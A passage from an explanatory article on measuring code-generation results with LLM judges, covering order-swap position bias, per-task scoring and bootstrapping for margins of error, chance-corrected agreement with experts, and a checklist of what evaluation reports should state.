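| 10% | 0.8 | 34% larger |
| 25% | 0.5 | 22% larger |
| 50% | 0.0 | the same |

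If a judge never changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, the second call adds no information about which model is better, and the script has counted every task twice.

The remedy is to give each task one score before calculating the margin of error: 1 if P wins in both orders, 0.5 if the verdict flips and 0 if P loses in both. If P wins in both orders on 200 tasks, loses in both on 175 and the verdict flips on 125, P's win rate is 52.5%. The margin of error is ±3.8 points when calculated from the 500 task scores, but ±3.1 from the 1,000 verdicts.

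Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the data, with repeats, and measures how much the result varies. It gives the same protection, but only if the script draws whole tasks and keeps both verdicts together. Fiedler does the same when comparing two models on the same questions, and draws the checked sample separately so that the interval also includes the uncertainty in s and t.

### What a report should state

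Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges has three parts, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026): grading the same output several times to see whether the score is stable, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using more than one judge.

The second part guards against the common mistake of relying on raw agreement with experts. If 90% of patches are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its s is 1 and its t is 0, so its verdicts don't help distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The first part can't detect position bias because it only repeats the same prompt. The guidance lists position bias as a problem, but none of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, includes an order swap.

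Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics in more detail. Together with the order effects described above, it suggests that a report on judged code should state:

- the exact version of the judge, its prompt and its settings, since error rates measured for one judge may not hold for another, a point also made in the title of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*
- whether the judge saw one order, a random order or both, and how the script counted flips, ties and unusable outputs
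- the number of flips towards each slot, and how often verdicts changed when the judge saw the same prompt again
- the raw score as well as any corrected score, with the name of the correction
- how the team chose and checked its sample, how large it was, and whether tests or people supplied the gold labels
- s and t for each model, with intervals, and the reason for sharing them if the models share one correction
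- a margin of error calculated over tasks, with a note of which sources of uncertainty it includes
- a weaker claim, or none, where s + t − 1 is low or differs between the models
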